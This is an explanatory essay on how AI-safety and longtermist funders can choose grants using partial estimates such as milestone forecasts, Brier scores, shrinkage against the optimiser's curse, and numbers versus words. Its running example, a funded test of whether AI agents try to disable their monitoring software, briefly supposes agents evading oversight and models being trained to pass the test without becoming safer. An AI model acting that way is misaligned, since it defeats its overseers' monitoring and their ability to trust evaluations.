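# Using probability estimates to choose among AI-safety and longtermist projects when their full value cannot be estimated

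## Choosing projects to fund without a full estimate of their value

Funders who want to make advanced AI safer, or to improve humanity's long-term prospects in other ways, choose among proposals whose final effects nobody can measure. Some of them estimate what they can, such as the probability that a team will finish its work on time, or how many times more valuable one grant is than another. Others read, talk to people and form an overall impression without stating probabilities. These choices now involve a lot of money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a platform for public grant proposals, lists thirteen funders of AI safety, and the largest, Coefficient Giving, is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026.

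Many of these funders are longtermists. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is among the main moral priorities of the present. Much longtermist giving aims to lower existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Many longtermists count advanced AI among the main sources of that risk. A funder who cares about AI safety but is not a longtermist faces much the same measurement problem.

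A funder has a fixed budget and receives proposals that would together cost far more. According to Manifund, a new initiative called grantmaking.ai had $1 million to give in one 2026 round and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 received about $30,000 each. So choosing among the endorsed proposals was harder than weeding out the bad ones.

### Why a full estimate is usually missing

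A full estimate here means a numerical estimate of everything a project does for the long-term future, per dollar. With full estimates, the funder could rank the projects and fund them from the top down until the money ran out.

Global health funders can at least attempt a full estimate of a project's value. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has compared grants for people alive today on a single scale. It estimated that unconditional cash transfers bring benefits worth about 100 times their cost, with high-end estimates of about 1,000 times for the best charities that still need money. It called its figures for scientific research and US policy "extremely rough", but it could still place them on the same scale, and trials can correct the estimates.

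Funders can't correct their estimates this way for projects meant to lower existential risk. Human extinction can happen at most once, so nobody can compare how often it occurs with and without a given kind of project. Most of the hoped-for benefit is also decades or centuries away. In *Cost effectiveness of Longtermist interventions* (2024), Kaleem asked an online forum for cost-effectiveness figures. A commenter called JWS replied that this was close to impossible by definition, because a funder can test malaria nets against vitamin supplements in randomised trials, but long-term effects come too late to update anyone's model. In a 2023 discussion, *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, another commenter, CEvans, had similarly argued that nobody can judge objectively how far one charity has reduced existential risk. These are forum comments rather than studies,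 but the point is clear without a study.

A full estimate of a project's value would have to multiply the chance that the project does what it promises, the amount by which success lowers existential risk, and the value of the future that this protects. A funder may be fairly confident about the chance of success, but the reduction in risk could be one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) or a thousandth of that. The full estimate would then vary by the same factor of a thousand.

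A grant also matters less if someone else would have paid for the project, and several funders often consider the same proposal. Manifund describes a joint funding scheme, Lightcone Commons, that imports applications from other platforms and lets certain people make immediate grants, which it then reimburses from whatever the next round allocates to the same project. Suppose there is a 60% chance that another funder would have covered a proposal in full. Then there is a 40% chance that the project depends on the grant, and a 60% chance that the grant frees the other funder's money for some unknown use. Muehlhauser (2017), writing for Open Philanthropy, listed coordination between philanthropists among the open questions that might affect its grantmaking.

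One response is to judge the people who choose the projects rather than the results. When Giving What We Can, which advises donors, recommended a fund for emerging risks, the first reason it gave was that the managers had solid processes for finding good grants. This is sensible, but someone still has to determine which processes pick better projects.

### Four kinds of partial estimate

A partial estimate is a number for one part of a project's value. Suppose two researchers ask for $150,000 to build a public test of whether AI agents try to disable the software that monitors them. A funder could make at least four different partial estimates for this proposal.

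The simplest is a milestone forecast, such as a 70% chance that the team publishes the test, with results for at least five AI models, by the end of 2027. The milestone is a proxy outcome, a checkable event that the funder forecasts in place of the value it cannot measure. Open Philanthropy has recorded forecasts of this type since early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. In one example from *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022), an investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by the start of 2018. A funder who ranked proposals by these percentages would end up with the least ambitious projects, because easy milestones get the highest percentages. A training course, for example, is 95% likely to hold its sessions.

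A relative value compares projects directly. The funder might judge the monitoring test to be worth three times as much as a $150,000 training course on the same list, without estimating the value of either in lives or reduced risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) built its grant process on judgements like this. Each adviser specifies how valuable further dollars would be for every application, and an algorithm then allocates money by following each adviser's priorities in turn. Relative values are more directly useful for choosing between projects than milestones are, but no event ever shows whether they were right. An outsider can check only whether one person's ratios are consistent with each other.

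The funder can also forecast what later evaluators will conclude. For example, it might estimate a 40% chance that three outside researchers, looking back in 2029, will rank the project in the top quarter of grants made in the same year as the project's. Prieto gives a real example of this too, a 75% chance that a trusted expert would call a grantee's work "very good" after two years. Evaluators can consider much that a milestone doesn't measure, such as whether anyone used the work, and someone can score the forecast once they reach a verdict. But the evaluators may share the funder's blind spots, so the funder could predict their verdict correctly even though the verdict is wrong.

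Last, the funder can estimate how much the donation changes an outcome's probability. With the grant, there might be a 14% chance that a leading AI company runs a test of this kind before releasing a model in 2028, compared with 10% without it. The grant's counterfactual effect on that outcome would then be four percentage points, at $37,500 per point. This is the only one of the four numbers that explicitly accounts for what would have happened anyway. It is also very hard to check, because the funder can observe only the result with the grant or the result without it.

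### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Where an event does settle a forecast, there are standard ways to grade the forecaster. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the milestones to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% come true. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. The Brier score reflects both. It is the mean squared gap between each forecast probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

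Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Here are five invented milestone forecasts.

| Proposal | Forecast | Milestone met? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 2 | 80% | yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 3 | 80% | no | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 4 | 10% | no | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 5 | 10% | no | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The squared gaps sum to 0.74, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.148. More than half of the score comes from the confident miss on proposal 3, and the other proposals add very little, because squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight.

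The score of 0.148 equals calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty. Two in three of the milestones forecast at 80% came true, and none of those forecast at 10% did. The calibration error is the squared difference between each forecast and the frequency for its group, averaged over all milestones, which is 0.015. Overall, two in five milestones came true. The resolution is the squared difference between each group's frequency and that 40%, averaged the same way, which is 0.107. The uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240, and it depends on the set of events, not on who forecast them.

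Calibration alone does little to help someone who has to choose. Prieto describes a simplified stock market in which half of all shares rise each month. Someone who gives every share a 50% chance of rising is perfectly calibrated but will never make any money. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes the more general point that a forecaster can be calibrated by always giving the base rate (the overall frequency of the event). More fine-grained forecasts would let people fit their decisions to what they care about.

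Suppose a funder can afford five of ten grant proposals. All ten cost the same and would be equally valuable if they succeeded, and five will succeed. One forecaster gives every proposal a 50% chance of success. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.25, but the funder can expect only 2.5 successes, the same as from picking at random. A second forecaster gives an 80% chance to five proposals, of which four succeed, and a 20% chance to the other five, of which one succeeds. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but they have a better Brier score of 0.16, and a funder who follows them gets four successes.

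Poorly calibrated forecasts can still be useful for choosing projects. If the second forecaster had said 40% and 10% instead, the calibration would have been poor, but the funder would still have picked the same five. Calibration matters when the funder compares a forecast with a fixed threshold, or with the forecasts of a colleague who uses the scale differently.

All of this takes many forecasts to establish. As *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) points out, a forecaster learns only the outcomes, never the true probabilities, and over a short run luck can affect scores more than skill does. If an ideal forecaster gives 70% to each of five independent milestones that really do have a 70% chance, three or fewer will come true about 47% of the time. In those cases, the forecaster scores no better than someone who said 50% for every milestone.

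### Accurate forecasts and better decisions

A good Brier score still does not show that anyone chose well. In meteorology, *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches what happens, from its value, meaning the benefit people get by using it to make decisions. Murphy also remarked that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value," as quoted in *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014).

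Forecasters with identical scores can give different probabilities for the same proposals. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) contains a mathematical example that can easily be adapted to grants. Two calibrated forecasters each assess 60 proposals, half of which will succeed. Forecaster A is certain that 10 will fail, certain that 10 will succeed, and gives the other 40 a 50% chance. Forecaster B gives 30 of them a 21% chance and the other 30 a 79% chance. Both forecasters have the same resolution and the same Brier score, about 0.167.

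If the funder has plenty of money and will back anything with a better than 25% chance, we can count each success as one unit and each grant as costing a quarter of a unit. The funder then nets 17.5 units by following A and about 16.2 by following B. A is more useful here because A's sure failures are well worth avoiding, whereas B's 21% proposals were nearly good enough to fund. If money is tight, so that the bar rises to 50% and each grant counts as half a unit, the funder nets only 5 units with A and about 8.7 with B. Most of A's forecasts are now exactly at the bar, so they don't help the funder decide. Which forecaster is better therefore depends on the funder's budget, which no accuracy score takes into account.

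*Probability Contracts* (2026) explains why. An expected Brier score averages the losses that decision makers would suffer across a range of costs, so a forecast with a better score can still lead to worse decisions at a particular cost. The effect also appears outside constructed examples. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared a conventional weather model with a machine-learning one on simulated decisions about frost protection, heat protection and wind power. Better forecasts did not reliably lead to better decisions, and the ranking of the two models could change between seemingly similar tasks. Raeth and Ludwig had to invent the costs, and decisions about weather differ greatly from decisions about grants. The gap between forecast performance and decision quality is probably wider for grants, where the forecast event is usually a proxy and the funder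 cannot write down the costs at all.

Partial estimates help a funder if adding them to informal reasoning produces a better set of projects than informal reasoning alone would. Because a good bet can lose, this has to be judged on average over many such choices. The comparison also has to be with informal reasoning done well, in which reviewers can assess applications against named criteria without stating probabilities. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, applied criteria of this kind when it cut more than 800 applications for alignment research to a shortlist of 101 and then funded 60. Its criteria were relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. Forecasts that are more accurate than chance may still add nothing to what such reviewers already know.

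Probability estimates may have some benefit. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* argues that they reduce the misunderstandings that vague language causes, and that they let people track how accurate forecasters are and learn whom to trust. But the estimates may also do harm. Making them takes time that staff could spend reading proposals, and a funder who always picks the project with the highest of many noisy estimates will tend to pick overestimated projects, a problem known as the optimiser's curse.

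The ideal test of whether probability estimates improve funding decisions would randomly split grantmakers into two groups, give both the same proposals, ask only one group for estimates, fund both groups' selections, and compare how much good each selection did for the long-term future. Nobody can make that final comparison. A realistic test would compare the selections on a proxy outcome, such as ratings by later evaluators who don't know which group chose each project, and would need separate evidence that the proxy correlates with long-term value. A funder's record of accurate forecasts is weaker evidence, because the forecasts may not have changed any grants. The most informative proposals are those that only one method would fund, since the estimates don't affect where the money goes on the rest.

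## Why rough numbers should help a choice, and how they can mislead it

Estimates can be badly wrong for every project on a list and still help a funder choose, as long as better projects tend to get higher numbers. How much they help depends on how strong that tendency is, how many projects there are, and how much the projects differ in value.

### How accurate an estimate has to be

Suppose a funder will back one of ten projects that cost the same, and has a rough number for the value of each. Call the correlation between these numbers and the true values *r*. It is 0 if the numbers are pure noise and 1 if they track the true values exactly. Assume also that estimates and true values are jointly normal. This means that both follow bell curves, and that a project whose estimate is *z* standard deviations above the average estimate has a true value that is, on average, *r* × *z* standard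 deviations above the average value. The funder picks the project with the largest *z*, so the expected gain over a random pick, in standard deviations of true value, is

gain = r × E[max of n standard normals]

The second factor is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten draws, it is 1.54.

| Correlation r | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
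|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

A funder whose estimates have a correlation of 0.3 with true value gets 30% of the gain that perfect knowledge would bring, even though the estimates leave 91% of the variation in value unexplained. If the standard deviation of value is half the average value, the top pick of ten is worth 23% more than the average project at *r* = 0.3, and 38% more at *r* = 0.5. Funding several projects lowers the gain per grant. For the grantmaking.ai round, which funded 33 of 91 endorsed proposals, the second factor would be about 1.0.

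The formula treats the true values as independent draws and the estimates as equally accurate for every project. It also compares the funder with someone who picks at random, which is too easy a test. Suppose the funder's informal impressions have a correlation of 0.4 with true value, and the numbers have a correlation of 0.3 with it. If the errors in the two are unrelated, the best weighted combination has a correlation of 0.47 with true value. If the numbers and the impressions have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the combination reaches only 0.42. If that correlation is 0.75, the numbers add nothing, because they are only a noisier copy of the funder's impressions.

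Bell curves also poorly describe projects whose effect on existential risk could be a basis point or a thousandth of that. Suppose instead that the logarithms of value and estimate are jointly normal, and that one standard deviation of value is a factor of ten. On average, the top pick of ten is then worth about 2.5 times as much as a random pick at *r* = 0.3, and 3.9 times as much at *r* = 0.5. So choosing well matters much more when values have fat tails, meaning that a few projects are worth far more than the rest. But a funder could use helpful estimates for years without noticing that they helped. In this example, a few very valuable projects raise the average to 14 times the median, while the top pick in a typical round at *r* = 0.3 is worth only about three times the median.

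### The optimiser's curse and shrinkage

The project with the highest estimate may be a good choice, but its estimate is usually much too high. Suppose each estimate equals the project's true value plus an independent error that averages zero, and the correlation between estimates and true values is *r* = 0.3. With ten projects, the highest estimate is on average 5.1 standard deviations of true value above the mean, but that project's true value is only 0.46 standard deviations above it.

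Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. A project can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and most top-ranked projects are overestimated to some degree. In their simplest example, three projects are all worth exactly 0, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a funder who picks that project expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With thirty such projects, the average disappointment would be about 2.0.

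Real differences between projects reduce the disappointment, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes an error in their simulation and raises their estimate of the disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. At that spacing, the funder still picks the best project 73% of the time.

The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes a naive estimate of what the choices will achieve too optimistic, but does not mean that the optimiser chooses badly. A funder that believes its inflated estimates may still spend too much this year, or move money into a field that looked better only because its estimates included more guesses.

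The remedy is shrinkage, which Smith and Winkler describe as "disciplined skepticism". The funder combines each estimate with what it would have expected beforehand. Suppose that true values across the pool of projects have mean *m* and standard deviation *s* (the prior), and that the error in an estimate *e* has standard deviation *t*. When two quantities are jointly normal, the best guess of one from the other follows a straight line, with a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. Because the error is independent of the true value, the covariance here is s². The variance of the estimate is s² + t². Therefore

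adjusted value = m + k × (e − m), where k = s² / (s² + t²)

The funder should keep a fraction *k* of the estimate's distance from the average, where *k* equals r². With a correlation of 0.5, the funder keeps a quarter of the distance. With a correlation of 0.3, the funder keeps 9%, which reduces 5.1 to 0.46.

Suppose a pool of projects has a mean value of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The funder has a speculative estimate for project A and a much firmer one for project B.

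| Project | Estimate | Error s.d. | Fraction kept (k) | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 4/13 = 0.31 | 2 + 0.31 × 8 = 4.5 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 2 + 0.80 × 4 = 5.2 |

A's estimate was four units higher than B's, but B is the better bet. The ranking changes only because the estimates have different errors. If the errors had the same standard deviation, both estimates would move the same fraction of the way towards the average, and A would stay ahead. With both standard deviations at 3, the adjusted values would be 4.5 for A and 3.2 for B. With both at 1, they would be 8.4 and 5.2. If only A's standard deviation changed and B's stayed at 1, A would rank first if its own were below about 2.45.

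So the curse is most likely to change a decision when a funder compares speculative projects with well-understood ones. A commenter on the forum thread *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cited Denrell and Liu (2012), which showed that choosing the top scorer can be predictably wrong when some scores are much less reliable than others. The commenter was worried about comparing AI safety research with cash transfers, because the value of the research is far more uncertain.

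### Karnofsky's case against literal expected values

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, arrived at the same formula while criticizing how some donors chose where to give. They multiplied rough guesses together to get an expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by probability, and gave wherever it was highest. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky objected that this gives a wild guess as much weight as a well-grounded estimate. Suppose someone can certainly save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. Under this method, they should let the child drown and donate the money. Charities would also have a reason to advertise high theoretical estimates and hide operational details that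 might lower them.

His clearest example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews, at the site's average of 3.66 stars, to each beer's real ones. Under that rule, the new restaurant scores 3.97 and the old one 4.70.

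Karnofsky then applies shrinkage to extravagant claims. Suppose the value of an action has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims its value is *X*, with an error whose standard deviation is also *X*. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). This is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000, so beyond a certain point larger claims should count for less. This would defeat many arguments that justify longtermist projects by combining a huge future with a tiny, made-up probability.

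That conclusion depends heavily on the bell curve, though. Karnofsky notes that applying the same analysis to logarithms can give a very different result. If the prior and the error each have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the funder halves the number of orders of magnitude by which a project is claimed to beat a typical one. A claim of 10,000 times as much good is adjusted to 100 times, and a claim of a million times to 1,000. Under this model, bigger claims count for more even after a severe discount. The choice between the two models can decide whether a longtermist project gets funded, and most of the evidence needed to settle it doesn't exist.

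Karnofsky did not want funders to run this calculation on every grant. He thought that people can rarely make the adjustment well with an explicit formula, and that intuition often draws on more relevant information. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he described an alternative, cluster thinking, which he contrasted with following a single chain of reasoning to its conclusion (sequence thinking). Cluster thinking, as *Sequence vs. cluster thinking* summarises it, means working out what several perspectives each imply and weighing those conclusions by how uncertain each perspective is.

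*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* compares the two methods using a choice between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does basic research to improve the odds of space colonisation. In sequence thinking, the funder multiplies a single chain of estimates, so a large enough guess about the number of future people can outweigh every doubt about the research. In cluster thinking, that guess can dominate only one of several perspectives, and the funder still has to consider the others, such as how similar plans have turned out.

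Cluster thinking limits the damage that one bad number can do. But a funder who never lets a single argument carry much weight may well miss a project that really is a thousand times better than the others, and when values are fat-tailed, most of the gain from selection comes from such projects. Cluster thinking can still include partial estimates, such as a milestone forecast or a relative value, among its perspectives.

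### Corrections when nobody knows the prior

Shrinkage needs a prior mean, a prior spread and the size of the error, and longtermist funders have not measured any of these. In the example above, a prior standard deviation of 3 instead of 2 would put project A ahead again, by 6.0 to 5.6. Even BeerAdvocate, which knows the average rating of all its beers, has no formal justification for adding ten imaginary reviews rather than one or a hundred. Karnofsky believed the site had once added more, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it reduced the number.

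Chris Smith, a former GiveWell analyst, argued in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019) that formal corrections give false comfort. He accepts that they may be excellent for an organisation with many past estimates and precise measurements of the projects' results. In other cases he calls them "wrong-way reductions", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that requires something people don't have. Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* had called the solution "rather straightforward", which is true of the mathematics.

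Smith also worries about the inputs, which he calls "hazy probabilities". When he estimates the chance that someone will emulate a whole human brain in his lifetime, he thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromises on 1 in 1,000. If a funder combines many such numbers, some projects will look promising only because of ignorance or error. Smith would instead favour projects that look good under several models, fund some work with quick feedback to learn which models are reliable, and strengthen society's general ability to handle problems.

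Commenters in the forum thread on *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* disagreed about whether this is an objection to shrinkage. One said that adjusted estimates are no longer predictably too high given the funder's beliefs, and that a lack of data is a separate problem. This commenter pointed out that Smith's advice would be just as good for someone evaluating projects picked at random, to whom the curse doesn't apply.

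Another commenter answered with an example about coins, to which we have added numbers. Someone has to pick the coin most likely to land heads from a set of nine. The chooser knows that one coin lands heads 60% of the time. The other eight are fair, but the chooser doesn't know this and considers every bias equally likely. After two flips of each coin, any unfamiliar coin that landed heads twice gets an adjusted estimate of 75% and ranks above the known coin. This happens to at least one of the eight 90% of the time, so the chooser finds the best coin only 10% of the time, compared with 11% for a random pick. The calculation is correct, but the prior greatly exaggerates how much the unfamiliar coins differ. A funder who exaggerates how much speculative projects differ could make the same mistake.

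The first commenter replied that the prior is at fault, not the method. This is true, but it doesn't help a funder who can't tell that the prior is wrong. Declaring ignorance doesn't help either. *My notes on why we can't take expected value estimates* rejects the idea that someone with a very weak prior can take rough estimates more or less literally. In the formula, a very large *s* makes *k* almost 1, which amounts to assuming that extremely good projects are common.

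Smith cited venture capitalists as evidence for his side because they face great uncertainty with a lot of money at stake and, he believes, seldom use Bayesian calculations. A commenter who had interned at a small venture firm agreed about the calculations but said that the firm used cruder quantitative estimates extensively. Neither Smith nor the commenter showed which of these practices make money for investors.

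Some of the missing information is easy to collect. If two reviewers score the same projects independently, and their errors are equally large and unrelated, the correlation between their scores equals *k*. If that correlation is 0.25, they should move each score three quarters of the way to the average. Reviewers who share a blind spot will agree too much, so this method will usually move scores too little, but that is better than leaving them unadjusted.

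### Whether informal reasoning avoids these problems

A funder who gives up on numbers still needs another way to choose. Michael Aird's *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities* (MichaelA 2020) examines seven possible downsides of numbers and whether more qualitative or intuitive methods do any better.

Choices made without numbers are also subject to the optimiser's curse. A reviewer who reads fifty proposals and backs the most exciting one has also selected partly for errors, and has no estimate of how large those errors are. Smith suggested that looking at an option from several perspectives may reduce the resulting disappointment. Aird replied that using several numerical models, or having several people supply the inputs, should do the same. Smith later agreed that cluster-style thinking "definitely doesn't make the Optimizer's Curse a non-issue".

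Informal reasoning usually saves time. GiveWell's researchers spend hundreds of hours a year on cost-effectiveness analysis, which Aird thinks is worthwhile because the results direct tens of millions of dollars and the models last for years. A smaller funder can use the selection formula to set a rough budget. If it is choosing one of ten proposals for a $150,000 grant, and the proposals are worth $150,000 on average with a standard deviation of $75,000, then estimates that raise the correlation between its assessments and true value from 0.40 to 0.47 are worth about $8,500, or $850 of staff time per proposal. If the estimates mostly repeat the reviewers' impressions and raise the correlation only to 0.42, they are worth about $1,900, or $190 per proposal, which is enough for a quick forecast but not a detailed model. In a comment on Aird's post, Nuño Sempere added that explicit cost-effectiveness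 analyses may be useless until people have shared, criticised and refined them.

Numbers can also leave out things that people know but can't put into words. Aird retells the psychologist Gary Klein's story of a fire lieutenant who became uneasy during what seemed to be a kitchen fire and ordered his crew out just before the living-room floor collapsed. The lieutenant credited extrasensory perception, but when Klein questioned him, he recalled that the room had been unusually hot and quiet. The fire was in the basement, and the floor had muffled it. If he had relied on a quick formula for the chance of collapse, he would probably have left out how quiet the room was.

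Kahneman and Klein, whom Aird quotes, give two conditions under which such intuitions are reliable. Identifiable cues must have a stable relationship to later events, and people must have had a chance to learn that relationship through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Grantmaking meets these conditions only in part. An experienced grantmaker has seen many teams, and usually finds out within a year or two whether they hired, published or broke up. A bad feeling about a team's ability to deliver therefore deserves some weight, even if the grantmaker can't explain it. But this feedback is slow, the cues that matter change in fast-moving fields, and grantmakers seldom learn what rejected applicants would have achieved. They get no clear feedback on a project's effect on existential risk. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is an unreliable sign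 of a valid judgement. Aird thinks explicit probabilities may often do better than intuition where the conditions fail. That is plausible when the estimate breaks a problem into parts, but the person supplying the probabilities hasn't had any feedback either.

Experiments can test whether numbers make people more overconfident than words do. A bare "14%" can look more reliable than it is, but a forecaster can attach a range to it. Ozzie Gooen also pointed out in the comments that people can check the calibration of probabilities much more easily than that of intuitions.

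A related fear is that people who have a number will stop looking for more information. Aird is unsure that they will, and notes that calculating the value of further information requires explicit probabilities. In the example of projects A and B, B leads by 5.2 to 4.5 after shrinkage, but the remaining uncertainty about A has a standard deviation of 1.7, so there is about a one-in-three chance that A is worth more than 5.2. If an investigation could reveal A's true value before the funder decided, the funder would switch to A in those cases, for an average gain of 0.36 units, or 7% of B's value. On a $150,000 grant, that would justify spending up to about $10,000 on the investigation, though a real one would reveal less and so justify less. A funder who had written down only "10 against 6", or "A seems stronger", could not have made this calculation.

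Aird guesses that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first estimate one hears, is worse with numbers. He quotes Jason Schukraft, then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, who declined to publish probabilities that invertebrates are sentient because such figures tend to "steal the show". A grant committee can reduce the problem by having members write down their estimates before they discuss a proposal. Schukraft also feared that publishing his probabilities would harm his organisation's reputation among scientists. A funder can keep its numbers private, although outsiders then can't check them. Aird also notes that people from the hard sciences may find purely qualitative reasoning vague. Sempere mentions another social drawback, that numbers might show earlier projects were not worth doing, but for a funder that is surely a reason to calculate them.

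### Probabilities for the wrong possibilities

Shrinkage and better calibration are not much use to a funder who has left out an important possibility. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on the blog The Violet Hour, makes this point with poker. A player who knows the rules and the deck can gain by calculating the odds of an opponent's hand, but someone who has never heard of a card game would do better to ask what is going on than to assign probabilities based on a confused picture of the game. The essay concludes that people need a good enough account of what could happen before explicit probabilities should guide their actions.

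A perfectly rational agent with unlimited computing power would not face this trade-off, because it would already have considered every possibility. But the essay argues that we can't conclude much about human practice from ideal agents. If people can't meet one of the conditions for ideal reasoning, meeting the other conditions more fully may not bring them closer to it.

A funder considering the public test of whether AI agents try to disable the software that monitors them might forecast whether the team will publish it and whether a leading company will use it. But the funder might never ask whether developers could train models to pass the test without making them any safer. The grant could therefore do harm even if both forecasts were well calibrated.

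The essay's example is the Future Fund, a longtermist funder that relied on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and collapsed when FTX did. The economist Tyler Cowen observed that hardly anyone at the fund saw the threat to the fund itself, and doubted that they could predict existential risk. Critics replied that failing to foresee FTX's collapse reveals almost nothing about someone's models of existential risks. The blogger Scott Alexander compared Cowen's reasoning to distrusting a climatologist because he failed to predict a shooting in his own neighbourhood. The essay replies that a climatologist applies a detailed model to a narrow field, while longtermists compare very different risks using a general and largely untested way of thinking. The collapse is one event and weak evidence about how well the fund's staff could judge AI projects, but it shows that people can fail to consider a risk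 even when they have a strong incentive to spot it.

The essay cites a reply from someone called Arden, who argues that funders have to decide anyway and will use some fuzzy version of expected value, so making the probabilities explicit should improve their reasoning. The essay grants that this puts useful pressure on people's thinking, but only if they are already aware of the relevant considerations. It also warns that a habit of exchanging probabilities can hide the real disagreement. When reviewers assessed a report by Joseph Carlsmith that estimated existential risk from AI by multiplying several probabilities, some objected to how he had framed the steps, an objection they could not have expressed by replacing his numbers with their own.

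This argument is weaker against milestone forecasts than against estimates of a project's effect on existential risk. The essay accepts aggregated forecasts of near-term geopolitical events, because similar mechanisms recur and the forecasters have track records. Whether a team will publish its test on time is a similar question. For the larger questions, a funder could ask reviewers to write down how a project might turn out useless or harmful before anyone gives a number. Reviewers would still miss some possibilities, but they would at least have looked for them before debating whether the right figure is 10% or 14%.

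## Experiments comparing numbers with words

Experiments can show whether "10%" tells a funder more than "unlikely", and whether people judge worse when asked for a percentage. Most of these experiments come from foreign policy, where analysts have long preferred words to numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro's government. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he thought this meant the odds were good, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018).

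### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues measured how much such vagueness reduces accuracy, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers took part in the Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania team that won a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. One question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

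All the volunteers gave percentages. The researchers replaced each percentage with the midpoint of its verbal category, then calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. They used seven equal categories to represent terms such as "unlikely" and "very likely", three to represent low, moderate and high confidence, and two to represent phrases like "we judge", which convey only that the analyst thinks something is probably true. With two categories, a forecast of 90% becomes 75%.

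The table gives the average increase in the Brier score across questions, with the median in brackets. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year of the tournament.

| Forecasters | Average score before rounding | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
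| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

For most people, seven categories are nearly as good as percentages. Using seven categories worsens a score of 0.153 by 1.9%, or about 0.003, which would be hard to notice in practice. Using only two worsens it far more, by roughly 0.05.

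The superforecasters' losses look large partly because they are averages of proportional changes. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to something that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0001. Rounding to seven categories turns the 1% into 7% and makes the score about 50 times worse, but 0.005 is still an excellent score. The superforecasters' median score was 0.032, so a 10% loss would add only about 0.003.

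Most of the superforecasters' loss of accuracy came from forecasts at the ends of the scale. Using seven equal categories made their scores 86% worse on average for forecasts in the top and bottom categories, but only 2% worse for forecasts near 50%. The US Director of National Intelligence recommends seven terms with narrower categories at both ends, which reduced the superforecasters' average loss from 40% to 6%.

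So seven well-defined words would work almost as well as percentages for a funder forecasting milestones with a 40% or 70% chance. Words are much worse for estimating how much a donation changes the chance of an outcome. If a grant raises the chance that a leading AI company runs a safety test from 10% to 14%, both figures fall into the lowest of seven equal categories, and the grant appears to have no effect. A change in existential risk of a few hundredths of a percentage point would not show up either.

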